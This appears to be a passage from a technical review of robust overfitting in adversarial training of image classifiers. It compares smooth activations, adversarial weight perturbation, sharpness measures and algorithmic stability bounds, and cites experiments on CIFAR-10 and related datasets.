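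Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and do not describe a separate validation set. They may have chosen 7 as the optimal peak from the test accuracies they report, which would favour a lucky run. If repeated runs varied by about 0.23 points, as in the ten baseline runs mentioned above, the best of seven equally good settings would look about 0.3 points better than it is. The variation could be larger with DAJAT. But three different functions with the same peak came within 0.30 points of one another, so luck in choosing the peak is unlikely to explain a three-point lead.

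The upper end of the range is less certain than the lower end. With α no higher than 50, softplus reaches a peak curvature of only 12.5, so the evidence that robust accuracy declines beyond 10 comes mostly from PSwish and the third function. The decline was steepest for the third function, so peak curvature alone no longer determines robust accuracy when curvature is high.

Peak curvature is also a poor guide to robust accuracy outside these families, as ELU's 43.11% at a peak of 1.0 showed. GELU slightly beats ReLU with a peak far below 4, and this result is probably relevant to PSwish too, because GELU is nearly identical to PSwish with α = 1.7. Most of the loss from low curvature therefore seems to occur below a peak of 1, and an activation doesn't need a peak of 4 to be useful.

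The tuned functions are very close to ReLU. For PSwish with α = 14, the slope rises from about 0 to about 1 as the input moves from −0.1 to 0.1. If neuron inputs follow a standard normal distribution, only about 8% of them fall in that interval. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the slope changes by 1.01, compared with exactly 1 for ReLU. The change in slope over this wider interval predicted the gaps in Singla and colleagues' experiments well, but here the two values are too close to explain a 3.42-point difference in robust accuracy.

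Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to a flatter training loss, based on Hessian measurements in ordinarily trained networks. The backward-pass experiments in *Smooth Adversarial Training* suggest a simpler possibility, that rounding the kink even slightly gives the attack and the weight updates better gradients. Those experiments used a one-step attack on ImageNet, and would need to be repeated with DAJAT on CIFAR-10 to test whether the same mechanism is at work there.

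These results don't show whether the tuned activations reduce robust overfitting, because Yu and colleagues don't compare the best and final checkpoints or report robust accuracy on the training images. A peak of 7 could lead to both higher robust accuracy and a larger drop from the best checkpoint to the final one.

### Why the lead over ReLU varies

Singla and colleagues tested one activation within Yu and colleagues' recommended range, PSwish with β = 10, which has a peak of 5. It had both the largest gap and the highest final robust accuracy of its series, but at the best checkpoint it beat ReLU by only 0.33 points. The next table compares SiLU and a sharper PSwish with ReLU on CIFAR-10, showing differences in robust accuracy in percentage points.

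| Experiment | SiLU minus ReLU | Sharper PSwish minus ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, ResNet-18, best checkpoint | −1.65 | +0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues, ResNet-18 | −1.05 | +1.18 |
| Dai and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | −3.56 | −0.03 |
| Dai and colleagues, ResNet-18, synthetic images | +0.40 | +1.53 |
| Dai and colleagues, WRN-28-10, synthetic images | −4.17 | +1.10 |
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-18 with DAJAT | −3.29 | +3.42 |

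The sharper PSwish beats SiLU in every row, by between 1.1 and 6.7 points. Its advantage over ReLU is smaller and less reliable. The evidence against very low peak curvature is therefore stronger than the evidence against ReLU's kink, at least for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Singla and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of robust overfitting for the sharper PSwish (β = 10). ReLU's best checkpoint reached 51.06%, so this PSwish must have peaked at about 51.39%. It finished at 50.63%, a drop of about 0.76 points, compared with 1.81 for ReLU. It therefore had the largest gap in its series but less than half of ReLU's drop. Single runs leave room for error, but this result doesn't support using the gap as a stand-in for robust overfitting.

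The choice of checkpoint could explain part of the difference between a lead of 0.33 points and one of 3.42. At the end of training, Singla and colleagues' PSwish led ReLU by 1.2 to 1.4 points, depending on which of their two ReLU figures is used, because ReLU had lost more robust accuracy since its peak. Yu and colleagues follow the original implementation of each training method and don't say which checkpoint they tested. If they tested the final one, some of their lead may come from a smaller drop after the peak rather than a higher peak.

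Singla and colleagues also used a weaker test attack (20-step PGD) than Yu and colleagues, who used AutoAttack. This probably isn't the main reason their results differ, because Dai and colleagues also used AutoAttack and found a lead of only 1.18 points for PSwish on ResNet-18.

The training method seems a more likely cause. DAJAT's augmented images make memorisation harder, so a network that can fit the training data more closely has more to gain. Dai and colleagues' synthetic images had a similar effect, increasing the lead over ReLU for all three smooth learnable activations on both networks. On ResNet-18, the lead of learned softplus grew from 0.82 to 3.11 points. With TRADES, the lead of PSwish on ResNet-18 grew from 0.8 to 1.9 points. Yu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES, but their results can't be compared directly because they appear only as a curve, without a matching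 figure for ReLU.

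## Whether flattening the loss over weights prevents robust overfitting

Yu and colleagues attribute the success of their tuned activations to a flatter training loss. If flatness helps, flattening the loss directly while keeping ReLU should help too. The best-known method for this removes most of the drop from best to final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also raises the peak. It is harder to show that flatness is the reason. Even if the loss gets sharper as robust overfitting sets in, or flatter networks are more robust on new images, it doesn't follow that making a network flatter causes the improvement.

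### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed attacking the weights as well as the images during training. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), has the objective

min over w of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of ℓ( f_{w+v}(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

Each image has its own perturbation δᵢ, but all images share the weight perturbation v. In each layer, the norm of v can be at most γ times the norm of the layer's weights, so γ = 0.01 lets the weights move by up to 1% of their norm. As with adaptive sharpness, this relative limit removes the effect of rescaling the layers.

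For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Perturb the images with ten PGD steps, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights uphill within the relative radius γ.
3. Compute the gradient again at the perturbed weights, using the same perturbed images.
4. Restore the original weights and apply this new gradient to them.

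One uphill step on the weights is enough, and it adds about 8% to the training time.

AWP is similar to SAM but uses the adversarial loss. Both compute the gradient at weights a finite step away from the current ones, so they respond to kinks in the loss without needing second derivatives.

Wu and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 five times per setting and tested it with 20-step PGD. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

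| Dataset and attack | Training | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Ordinary adversarial | 52.79 | 44.44 | 8.35 |
| | AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Ordinary adversarial | 27.22 | 20.82 | 6.40 |
| | AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 0.43 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | Ordinary adversarial | 53.36 | 44.49 | 8.87 |
| | AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 3.25 |
| SVHN, Euclidean | Ordinary adversarial | 66.87 | 65.03 | 1.84 |
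| | AWP | 72.57 | 67.73 | 4.84 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raises final robust accuracy by 10.29 points, of which 7.69 come from a smaller drop after the peak and 2.60 from a higher peak. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes AWP's gain mainly to reducing robust overfitting. On SVHN under the ℓ∞ attack, though, the higher peak accounts for about half of the gain.

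The fully trained AWP network also has higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the early-stopped ordinary network, at 54.73% against 52.79%. In the experiments of Singla and colleagues, fully trained SiLU networks did not outperform early-stopped ordinary ones. However, the fully trained AWP network has lower clean accuracy than the early-stopped ordinary network, at 81.11% against 85.57%.

Under the Euclidean attack on SVHN, AWP makes both the best and the final network more robust. It also increases the drop in robustness from the best network to the final one, so AWP would look harmful if judged by the drop alone.

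The higher peak also appears under AutoAttack, so a weak test attack doesn't explain it. On a wide ResNet, AWP raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% with ordinary adversarial training, and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES.

### Sharpness rises as robust overfitting sets in

Wu and colleagues plotted the adversarial training loss along random directions in weight space, recomputing the attack at every point. Two earlier studies had reused adversarial images made for the original weights, which are less effective once the weights change. Those studies hadn't found the expected link between sharpness and the robust generalization gap.

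In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The loss surface was flat before the peak and grew steadily sharper after it, as the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets widened. With smoother learning-rate schedules, the gap began to widen much later, and the surface also sharpened later. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and with two other architectures.

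Stutz, Hein and Schiele put numbers on this in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They measured average-case and worst-case sharpness on the robust loss, which is the average cross-entropy after an attack on each image. The random weight changes were at most half the norm of each layer, and the worst-case search used a much smaller radius. (The paper gives this radius as 0.00075 of the layer's norm in one place and 0.003 in another.)

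To compute the average, they drew ten random weight changes for each batch of test images and ran a new attack on the images after each change. For the worst case, they searched jointly for changes to the weights and images that raise the loss, using 20 gradient steps and ten restarts.

In their ReLU baseline on CIFAR-10, both measures rose along with the robust test loss once overfitting began. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian also rose, but it depended on the scale of the weights. Doubling the baseline's convolutional weights lowered it from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936, with no change in robustness in either case.

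The timing is therefore well established, but it doesn't show which change causes the other, because the network also fits its training images more closely and becomes more confident during the same epochs.

### Whether flatter networks are more robust

Stutz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between average-case sharpness and robust test loss across all the networks they trained, and a rank correlation of 0.87. Their main table lists 19 networks, but the correlation also covers variants with other settings. The total must be roughly 75 or more for a correlation of 0.85 to reach the reported significance level, p below 10⁻²¹. Many of these networks used versions of the same method, so they weren't independent tests.

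The correlation depended heavily on how sharpness was measured. It was only 0.54 for worst-case sharpness, and 0.27 for the average-case sharpness of the loss on unaltered images.

It also matters that the correlation is with robust loss. Stutz and colleagues found that when robust loss is above about 2.3, the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes, reducing it mostly makes the network less confident in its mistakes and barely changes how many it makes.

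The 19 networks in the main table allow a check against the other quantities. Ranking them by average-case sharpness and by each of four error measures gives these correlations:

| Quantity | Rank correlation with sharpness |
|---|---|
| Robust training error | −0.87 |
| Best-to-final drop | 0.76 |
| Robust test error, final checkpoint | 0.72 |
| Robust test error, best checkpoint | −0.09 |

Flatter networks lose less robustness after their peak and have lower final error. But sharpness is most closely related to training error, so the flat networks are largely the ones that fitted their training data less closely. Sharpness at the end of training is also almost unrelated to how robust the network was at its peak.

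Comparing networks that fit the training data about equally well weakens the case further. Five of the 19 misclassify between 43% and 48% of the training images under attack. The flattest of them, trained with Entropy-SGD (a method designed to find flat minima), has the highest test error of the five, at 58.6%. The sharpest, trained with a strong augmentation scheme called AutoAugment, has a test error of 54.0%. These results don't support the usual trend of lower test error in flatter networks, though five networks trained in different ways are too few to establish the reverse.

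Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary training, using adaptive sharpness. They trained 200 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error well among models with the same augmentation settings. But across all models, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the output scores.

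The relationship was no better in larger models. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%. Among fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual kinds of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace much of this to the learning rate. A high rate tends to produce flatter models, but in fine-tuning it can also destroy useful features the model has already learned.

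These experiments show that a correlation across one collection of networks may disappear in another. They don't contradict the correlation of 0.85, because none of them measured adversarial robustness.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also gave a simple example where two reasonable definitions of sharpness disagree. In a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, a suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sharpness of 1 on both measures, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have an average-case sharpness of 2 and a worst-case sharpness of 0.5. The first model is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which model generalizes better depends on whether the true relationship involves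 few inputs or many.

*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares centralized and decentralized adversarial training across several machines. In centralized training, all machines share one set of weights, while in decentralized training, each machine keeps its own copy and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies. The paper's theory predicts that, with weak attacks and large batches, decentralized training escapes sharp minima faster and so ends in flatter ones.

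The experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet agreed for weak attacks. Under strong attacks, decentralized training sometimes produced the sharper network, but with large batches its networks still had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the poor optimization of the centralized networks. They judged flatness from plots and compared trained networks rather than drops in robust accuracy, so the result is evidence about whether flatter networks are more robust, but not about robust overfitting itself.

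### SiLU, Mish and GELU on the weight surface

If low-curvature activations reduced robust overfitting by flattening the loss over weights, networks with less robust overfitting should also have a flatter loss. Stutz and colleagues measured both overfitting and flatness on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, replacing ReLU with three smooth activations in turn. The errors are percentages, measured under AutoAttack.

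| Activation | Training error | Test error, best | Test error, final | Drop | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10.7 | 54.6 | 62.8 | 8.2 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| GELU | 3.2 | 56.7 | 61.1 | 4.4 | 1.55 | 4.12 |
| Mish | 5.3 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 6.1 | 1.56 | 3.54 |
| SiLU | 5.6 | 53.7 | 60.0 | 6.3 | 1.71 | 4.20 |

All three smooth activations are sharper than ReLU by the average-case measure but flatter by the worst-case measure. Part of the worst-case difference may be due to chance, since retraining the ReLU network changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1. Stutz and colleagues write in the main text that these activations "also seem to improve flatness", but they conclude in the appendix that the activations do not significantly affect flatness or robust overfitting.

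The drops are smaller than ReLU's, but SiLU's is still 6.3 points. GELU has the smallest drop mainly because its best checkpoint is the worst of the four. Stutz and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so each error rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and the two-point advantage of SiLU and Mish is weak evidence.

The SiLU network fits the training images better than the ReLU network here, and its gap is slightly larger (54.4 points against 52.1). In Singla and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the SiLU network misclassified 44% of the training images under attack, and its gap was less than a quarter of the ReLU network's. Low activation curvature evidently doesn't always make a network underfit or shrink its gap.

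It isn't clear what caused the difference. Stutz and colleagues report a weight decay of 0.005, ten times the value Singla and colleagues used. Stronger weight decay would normally make it harder to fit the training data closely, so it doesn't explain SiLU's low training error. The initial learning rate, the number of epochs and the training attack could all contribute.

### Whether flatness causes the improvement

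Experiments with AWP give the best evidence of a causal effect because they change the training procedure instead of comparing existing networks. Stutz and colleagues independently found that AWP cut the drop in robust accuracy from 8.2 points to 0.7 under AutoAttack, almost the same change as in the original CIFAR-10 experiment.

But AWP also stops the network from fitting its training data closely. In the same comparison, it raised robust training error from 10.7% to 43.1%. AutoAugment raised it to 47.9%, and its drop was only 0.5 points without any explicit attempt to flatten the loss. Stutz and colleagues note that less overfitting generally came with higher robust loss on the training images, whichever method they used.

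However, limited fitting can't easily explain AWP's higher peak, because three ordinary forms of regularization barely raised the peak. Wu and colleagues compared AWP on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on squared weights, cutout and mixup. These raised the final accuracy from 44.44% to between 47.37% and 50.37%, but none improved the peak by more than 0.1 points, whereas AWP improved it by 2.60.

It remains uncertain whether flatness explains the benefit of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), because flattening the loss in another way didn't help. Wu and colleagues also trained networks with random weight perturbations. Perturbations of size up to γ = 0.3 had little effect on the loss surface or test accuracy. At γ = 1, the surface became about as flat as with AWP at γ = 0.005, but robust test accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to poor training accuracy, since such large random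 perturbations make the network hard to train.

A measure of sharpness that predicts robustness well may still be a poor target for training, which also limits what we can conclude from the correlation of 0.85. Sharpness under random weight changes predicts robust loss better than worst-case sharpness does, yet training against worst-case changes helps and training against random changes hardly does.

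More flattening isn't always better with AWP either. At γ = 0.02, Wu and colleagues obtained their flattest surface and smallest gap, but accuracy fell on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* likewise found that small weight perturbations raise the best robust accuracy a little and large ones lower it significantly. The paper's explanation is that the network has to use capacity to resist changes to its weights, which leaves less for resisting changes to the images.

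Wu and colleagues support AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected error on new data. The bound includes the average rise in loss under random weight changes, and AWP reduces an upper limit on that rise. It also includes a complexity term, which they treat as a constant. For random changes about as large as the weights themselves, this term is roughly 4·√(p/2n), with p weights and n training images. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the term is about 42. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing for this network, and smaller weight changes make the term even larger.

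*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why data augmentation might work by flattening the loss over weights. For a given image, a small change in the weights has the same effect on the output as some change to the image. So if augmentation makes the loss zero throughout a neighbourhood of every training image, the loss must also be zero for a range of nearby weights.

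The theorem compares the least flat zero-loss solutions with and without augmentation, so it doesn't predict which solution training will find. It also concerns the loss on unaltered or augmented images, and Stutz and colleagues measured only a weak relationship between the flatness of the loss on unaltered images and robust loss.

*Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* (Chen et al., 2021) combines two kinds of smoothing. It averages the weights over the course of training, which tends to lead to flatter minima, and it uses distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of a trained "teacher" network. Because the method also changes the training targets, its success can't be credited to flatness alone.

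Later experiments tested the two ingredients separately. With weight averaging alone, Stutz and colleagues measured a best robust error of 53.0%, compared with 54.6% for the baseline. The error still rose by 7.0 points to 60.0% by the end of training, compared with a rise of 8.2 points for the baseline, and sharpness hardly changed. Averaging alone therefore did little to prevent robust overfitting in that setting.

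Distillation can have a much larger effect. Lee and Chung trained networks to imitate earlier versions of themselves. A teacher taken from the most robust epoch reduced robust overfitting, while one from the end of training made it worse.

They explain the difference by the teacher's confidence on training images that the student can't learn robustly. Let q be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class in a two-class problem, and f the student's score for that class. The student's loss is

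q·ln(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − q)·ln(1 + e^f)

At q = 0.5, the loss is lowest at f = 0, so a student that has learned nothing useful about the image cannot lower the loss by changing f. If q is close to 1 (ordinary labels have q = 1), the loss keeps falling as f grows. The student then has to raise f, and Lee and Chung prove in a simplified model that it does so by memorizing noise.

This account explains overfitting by what the training targets force the network to fit, without referring to flatness. Memorizing noise could also make the loss sharper. Sharpness and robust overfitting would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

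## Whether non-smoothness itself causes robust overfitting

Lee and Chung trace robust overfitting to training images that a network can fit only by memorizing noise. Another theory is that robust overfitting occurs because the adversarial loss, as a function of the weights, has kinks. Replacing a single training image can change the outcome of gradient descent more on a loss with kinks than on a smooth one. If the kinks are the main cause, smoothing the training problem should prevent robust overfitting.

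### Uniform stability

Take two training sets, S and S′, that differ in only one of their n examples, and run the same training algorithm A on both. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every such pair and every possible test example z,

E[ h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z) ] ≤ s

Here h is the loss, and the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order of the examples.

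The constant s bounds the expected generalization gap, measured in loss. Suppose we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain. The old example is now unseen, and its loss has changed by at most s. So, on average, the losses on seen and unseen examples differ by at most s.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, calculated s for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time. They assumed that the loss is convex, that its slope is never steeper than L, and that it is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move. If the step sizes α_t are at most 2/β, then after T steps

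s ≤ (2L²/n) · Σ α_t

The proof tracks the distance between the two sets of weights. Most steps use an example that S and S′ share, and on a smooth convex loss such a step never pushes the weights further apart. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs and can add at most 2α_t·L to the distance. Summing these additions and multiplying by L gives the bound, which shrinks as the training set grows. A similar result holds for non-convex losses, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls that bound much weaker.

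### How a kink pushes weights apart

On a loss with a kink, a gradient step can move the weights of two runs apart even when both runs use the same example. With the loss |w| and a step size of 0.1, for example, runs at w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 have slopes of 1 and −1, so the next step moves them to −0.09 and 0.09, nine times as far apart as before. On the smooth loss w²/2, the same step size would bring them slightly closer together.

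Convexity still limits the damage. Each shared step can add at most 4α²L² to the squared distance, so T steps of equal size α can separate the weights by at most about 2αL√T. In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020), Bassily, Feldman and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds for this case. Up to constant factors, the bound on the gap is

L²α√T + L²αT/n

The first term doesn't contain n, so for a given step size and number of steps, more data can't reduce it. The lower bounds show that some non-smooth losses do have this term. But smaller steps can reduce it, since halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves αT the same and lowers α√T by about 30%. Bassily and colleagues therefore concluded that gradient descent is less stable on non-smooth losses but still stable enough for useful guarantees.

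### The kink that the attacker creates

Choosing the worst perturbation can put a kink in the loss even if the model is perfectly smooth. Take a logistic classifier with one weight w, one input x and a label y of 1 or −1. Its ordinary loss, log(1 + exp(−ywx)), is smooth in w. An attacker who can move x by up to ε gains most by moving it the full distance in the harmful direction, which gives the adversarial loss

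h(w) = log(1 + exp(−ywx + ε|w|))

At w = 0, the slope is ½(−yx − ε) on the left and ½(−yx + ε) on the right, so it jumps by ε. The jump occurs because the attacker's best perturbation reverses direction when w changes sign.

If yx = 1 and ε = 0.1, the slopes are −0.55 and −0.45, and gradient descent passes straight over the kink. If yx = 0.05 instead, the slopes are −0.075 and 0.025, so the kink is the minimum, and gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps jumping back and forth across it.

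Adversarially trained ReLU networks therefore have two sources of kinks, the activation and the attacker. Replacing ReLU with SiLU removes only the activation's kinks.

The adversarial loss would be smooth if the ordinary loss were smooth and strongly concave in the input, because the attacker would then have a single best perturbation that shifted gradually with the weights. The logistic loss is convex in the input, so the best perturbation is at one end of the allowed range. Strong concavity isn't realistic for neural networks either.

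### Approximate smoothness

In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), Xing, Song and Cheng used the bound for non-smooth losses to explain poor robust generalization in adversarial training, and proposed adding noise during training as a remedy. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022), Xiao, Fan and colleagues objected that this bound doesn't depend on the budget ε. As ε approaches zero, adversarial training turns into ordinary training, which generalizes much better, but the bound stays the same.

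Their alternative is a condition between smooth and non-smooth. A loss is η-approximately smooth if, for any two sets of weights,

‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η

The gradient can jump by at most η. For the adversarial loss, η = 2L_z·ε, where L_z is the most that the weight gradient can change per unit of movement in the input. The factor of 2 arises because the attacker may switch between perturbations on opposite sides of the image, up to 2ε apart. In the logistic example, L_z is ½ at w = 0, so the formula gives exactly the jump of ε. The theorem uses the largest L_z over all weights, which is about 1.1 here, so it allows a jump of about 2.2ε.

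With this condition, a shared step can separate the weights by at most α_t·η, and the gap is at most

L · (η + 2L/n) · Σ α_t

At ε = 0, this bound has the same form as the one for smooth losses. Otherwise it contains the extra term Lη·Σα_t, which more data doesn't reduce.

To explain why test performance gets worse, Xiao and colleagues add a bound on how far training is from the lowest possible training loss. With a constant step size, the sum is

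LηαT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The third term falls as training continues and the first two rise, so the sum is lowest at αT = D/√(Lη + 2L²/n). With L = 1, η = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, that is 3.2D. With η = 0, it is 158D. The formula therefore predicts overfitting in ordinary training as well, but about 50 times later.

The next table compares the three bounds for L = 1, α = 0.01, n = 50,000 and η = 0.1, leaving out constant factors.

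| Assumption about the convex loss | Bound on the gap | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | L²αT/n | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| Non-smooth | L²α√T + L²αT/n | 0.1 | 1 |
| η-approximately smooth | LηαT + L²αT/n | 0.1 | 10 |

An approximately smooth convex loss also meets the conditions for the non-smooth bound, so the smaller of the two bounds applies. In long runs, this is the non-smooth bound, which does not depend on ε. Xiao and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the term LηαT, which is the largest in their bound when T is large, but their bound is then the looser of the two. They also prove a lower bound with a term that depends on ε and grows as ηα√T, though the proof uses a specially built maximum of straight lines rather than the adversarial loss of a network.

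Xiao and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and attack budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets, as their theory predicts. The decline was close to linear in T at the smallest budget and closer to √T at large ones. They don't explain this difference, and they give no error bars. The faster decline at larger budgets also fits Lee and Chung's account, since a stronger attack presumably leaves more training images that the network can fit only by memorizing noise.

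*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) replaces the worst case over training sets with an average over the data distribution. Its bound for convex losses also depends on how much the gradient varies between examples and on the loss at the starting weights. Even with this averaging, the bound still contains the term LηαT, to which Xiao and colleagues attribute robust overfitting.

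### Smoothing the training problem

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, tried to remove the extra term by changing the optimization. They introduce a second set of weights u and replace the training loss R(w) with

min over u of min over w of [ R(w) + (p/2)·‖w − u‖² ]

The lowest value and the best weights stay the same, because setting u = w makes the penalty zero. The inner minimum, as a function of u, is called the Moreau envelope of R. For R(w) = |w|, the envelope rounds the kink at zero into a parabola. It equals pu²/2 when |u| is at most 1/p and |u| − 1/(2p) otherwise.

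The algorithm alternates between two operations:

1. Train w for a number of steps, typically one epoch, on the adversarial loss plus the penalty that pulls w towards u.
2. Move u part of the way towards w, by setting u to τu + (1 − τ)w.

The final classifier uses u. The network's activations and the attacker's budget are unchanged, so both sources of kinks remain in R.

In theory, this removes the term that doesn't shrink with more data, even if the loss is non-convex. The guarantee requires p to be large enough to make the inner problem strongly convex. That problem must also be solved accurately, for which the analysis allows on the order of n² steps. With 50,000 images, n² is 2.5 billion, while training for 200 epochs with batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps.

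In practice, robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The 2024 paper shows this in plots and doesn't state the best-to-final drops. It does give robust accuracies under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Training loss | Extra unlabelled images | Ordinary | Moreau envelope | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | No | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
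| Adversarial | Yes | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| TRADES | Yes | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

The ordinary figures come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, so differences in implementation may account for some of the gain.

The more serious doubt is whether the envelope contributes anything. At p = 0 the penalty disappears, and u is a running average of the weights. Using TRADES on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues got 63.17% robust accuracy at p = 0. At 11 other values of p, from 0.00001 to 100,000, accuracy ranged from 62.40% to 63.86%, with a mean of 63.10%. The amount of averaging mattered far more. Raising τ from 0, where u just copies the latest w, to 0.995 increased accuracy from 56.86% to 63.17%.

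The results for large p are odd. With the learning rate of 0.1 that the paper uses elsewhere, a plain gradient step on the penalty at p = 100,000 would multiply the distance between w and u by almost 10,000. Training evidently did not diverge, so the penalty was probably much weaker in practice than the formula implies.

The method's success is therefore mostly evidence for weight averaging. The 2022 analysis by Xiao and colleagues gives some theoretical support for averaging, showing that averaging the weights over training halves the bound on the gap. But the halved bound still contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. The evidence for averaging is also mixed, since averaging did little to prevent robust overfitting in Stutz and colleagues' experiments.

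### The theory against the training curves

The stability bounds grow with the sum of the step sizes, so the learning-rate schedule determines when they rise. In the usual schedule, the learning rate is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. About 95% of the sum has accumulated by epoch 100, so the bound on the gap for convex losses barely rises after that. But robust overfitting typically begins right after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100.

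Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the robust generalization gap grew throughout training, while robust test accuracy rose for the first 100 epochs and then fell. This doesn't contradict the bounds, since they are upper limits, but they don't explain why test accuracy falls when it does.

The activation experiments count against the simplest version of the theory, that kinks themselves cause robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, LeakyReLU with k = 0.5 has a small gap despite its kink, and the smooth activation LiSHT has a larger gap and a larger drop than ReLU. Adversarial weight perturbation also removes most of the drop on CIFAR-10 without removing the kinks from either source.

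A version in which the size of the jumps matters would fit these results better. In a network with one hidden neuron, v·σ(wx + b), the derivative of the output with respect to b is v·σ′(wx + b). If an attack pushes a LeakyReLU neuron across its kink, this derivative changes by |v|·(1 − k). Because the change happens over zero distance, L_z is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. But the proof uses L_z only to bound how much the gradient can change within the attacker's reach, and that change is finite. If η included the jump directly, a smaller slope difference would mean a smaller η. For smooth activations, η would depend on how much the slope changes over the distance an attack moves a neuron's input, and a measure of this kind ranked the gaps in Singla and colleagues' experiments well.

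Neither stability paper by Xiao's groups derives such a bound. The 2022 paper justifies its smoothness assumption for ReLU by citing results on very wide networks, and Wang and colleagues leave finding suitable assumptions for ReLU networks to future work.

Even a bound of that kind would limit only the generalization gap. An algorithm that returned the same weights regardless of the training data would be perfectly stable and have an expected gap of zero, but it would learn nothing. On CIFAR-10, low-curvature activations closed the gap mainly by lowering training accuracy, so greater stability there could just be another sign of underfitting.

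### The attacker's loss as the cause

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the problem lies in the loss the attacker maximizes. The attacker's goal is to cause a misclassification, but PGD raises the cross-entropy loss instead. Cross-entropy is a sound loss for training the network because, suitably scaled, it is never lower than the classification error, so reducing it limits the error. But this bound doesn't help the attacker, because a high cross-entropy doesn't imply a misclassification.

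Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the prediction is still correct. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is only 0.71, but the prediction is wrong. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation.

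Robey and colleagues propose the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), which works as follows:

1. For each wrong class j, search for the perturbation that most increases the margin f_j − f_y, the score of class j minus that of the correct class y.
2. Among these perturbations, keep the one with the largest margin.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the resulting image.

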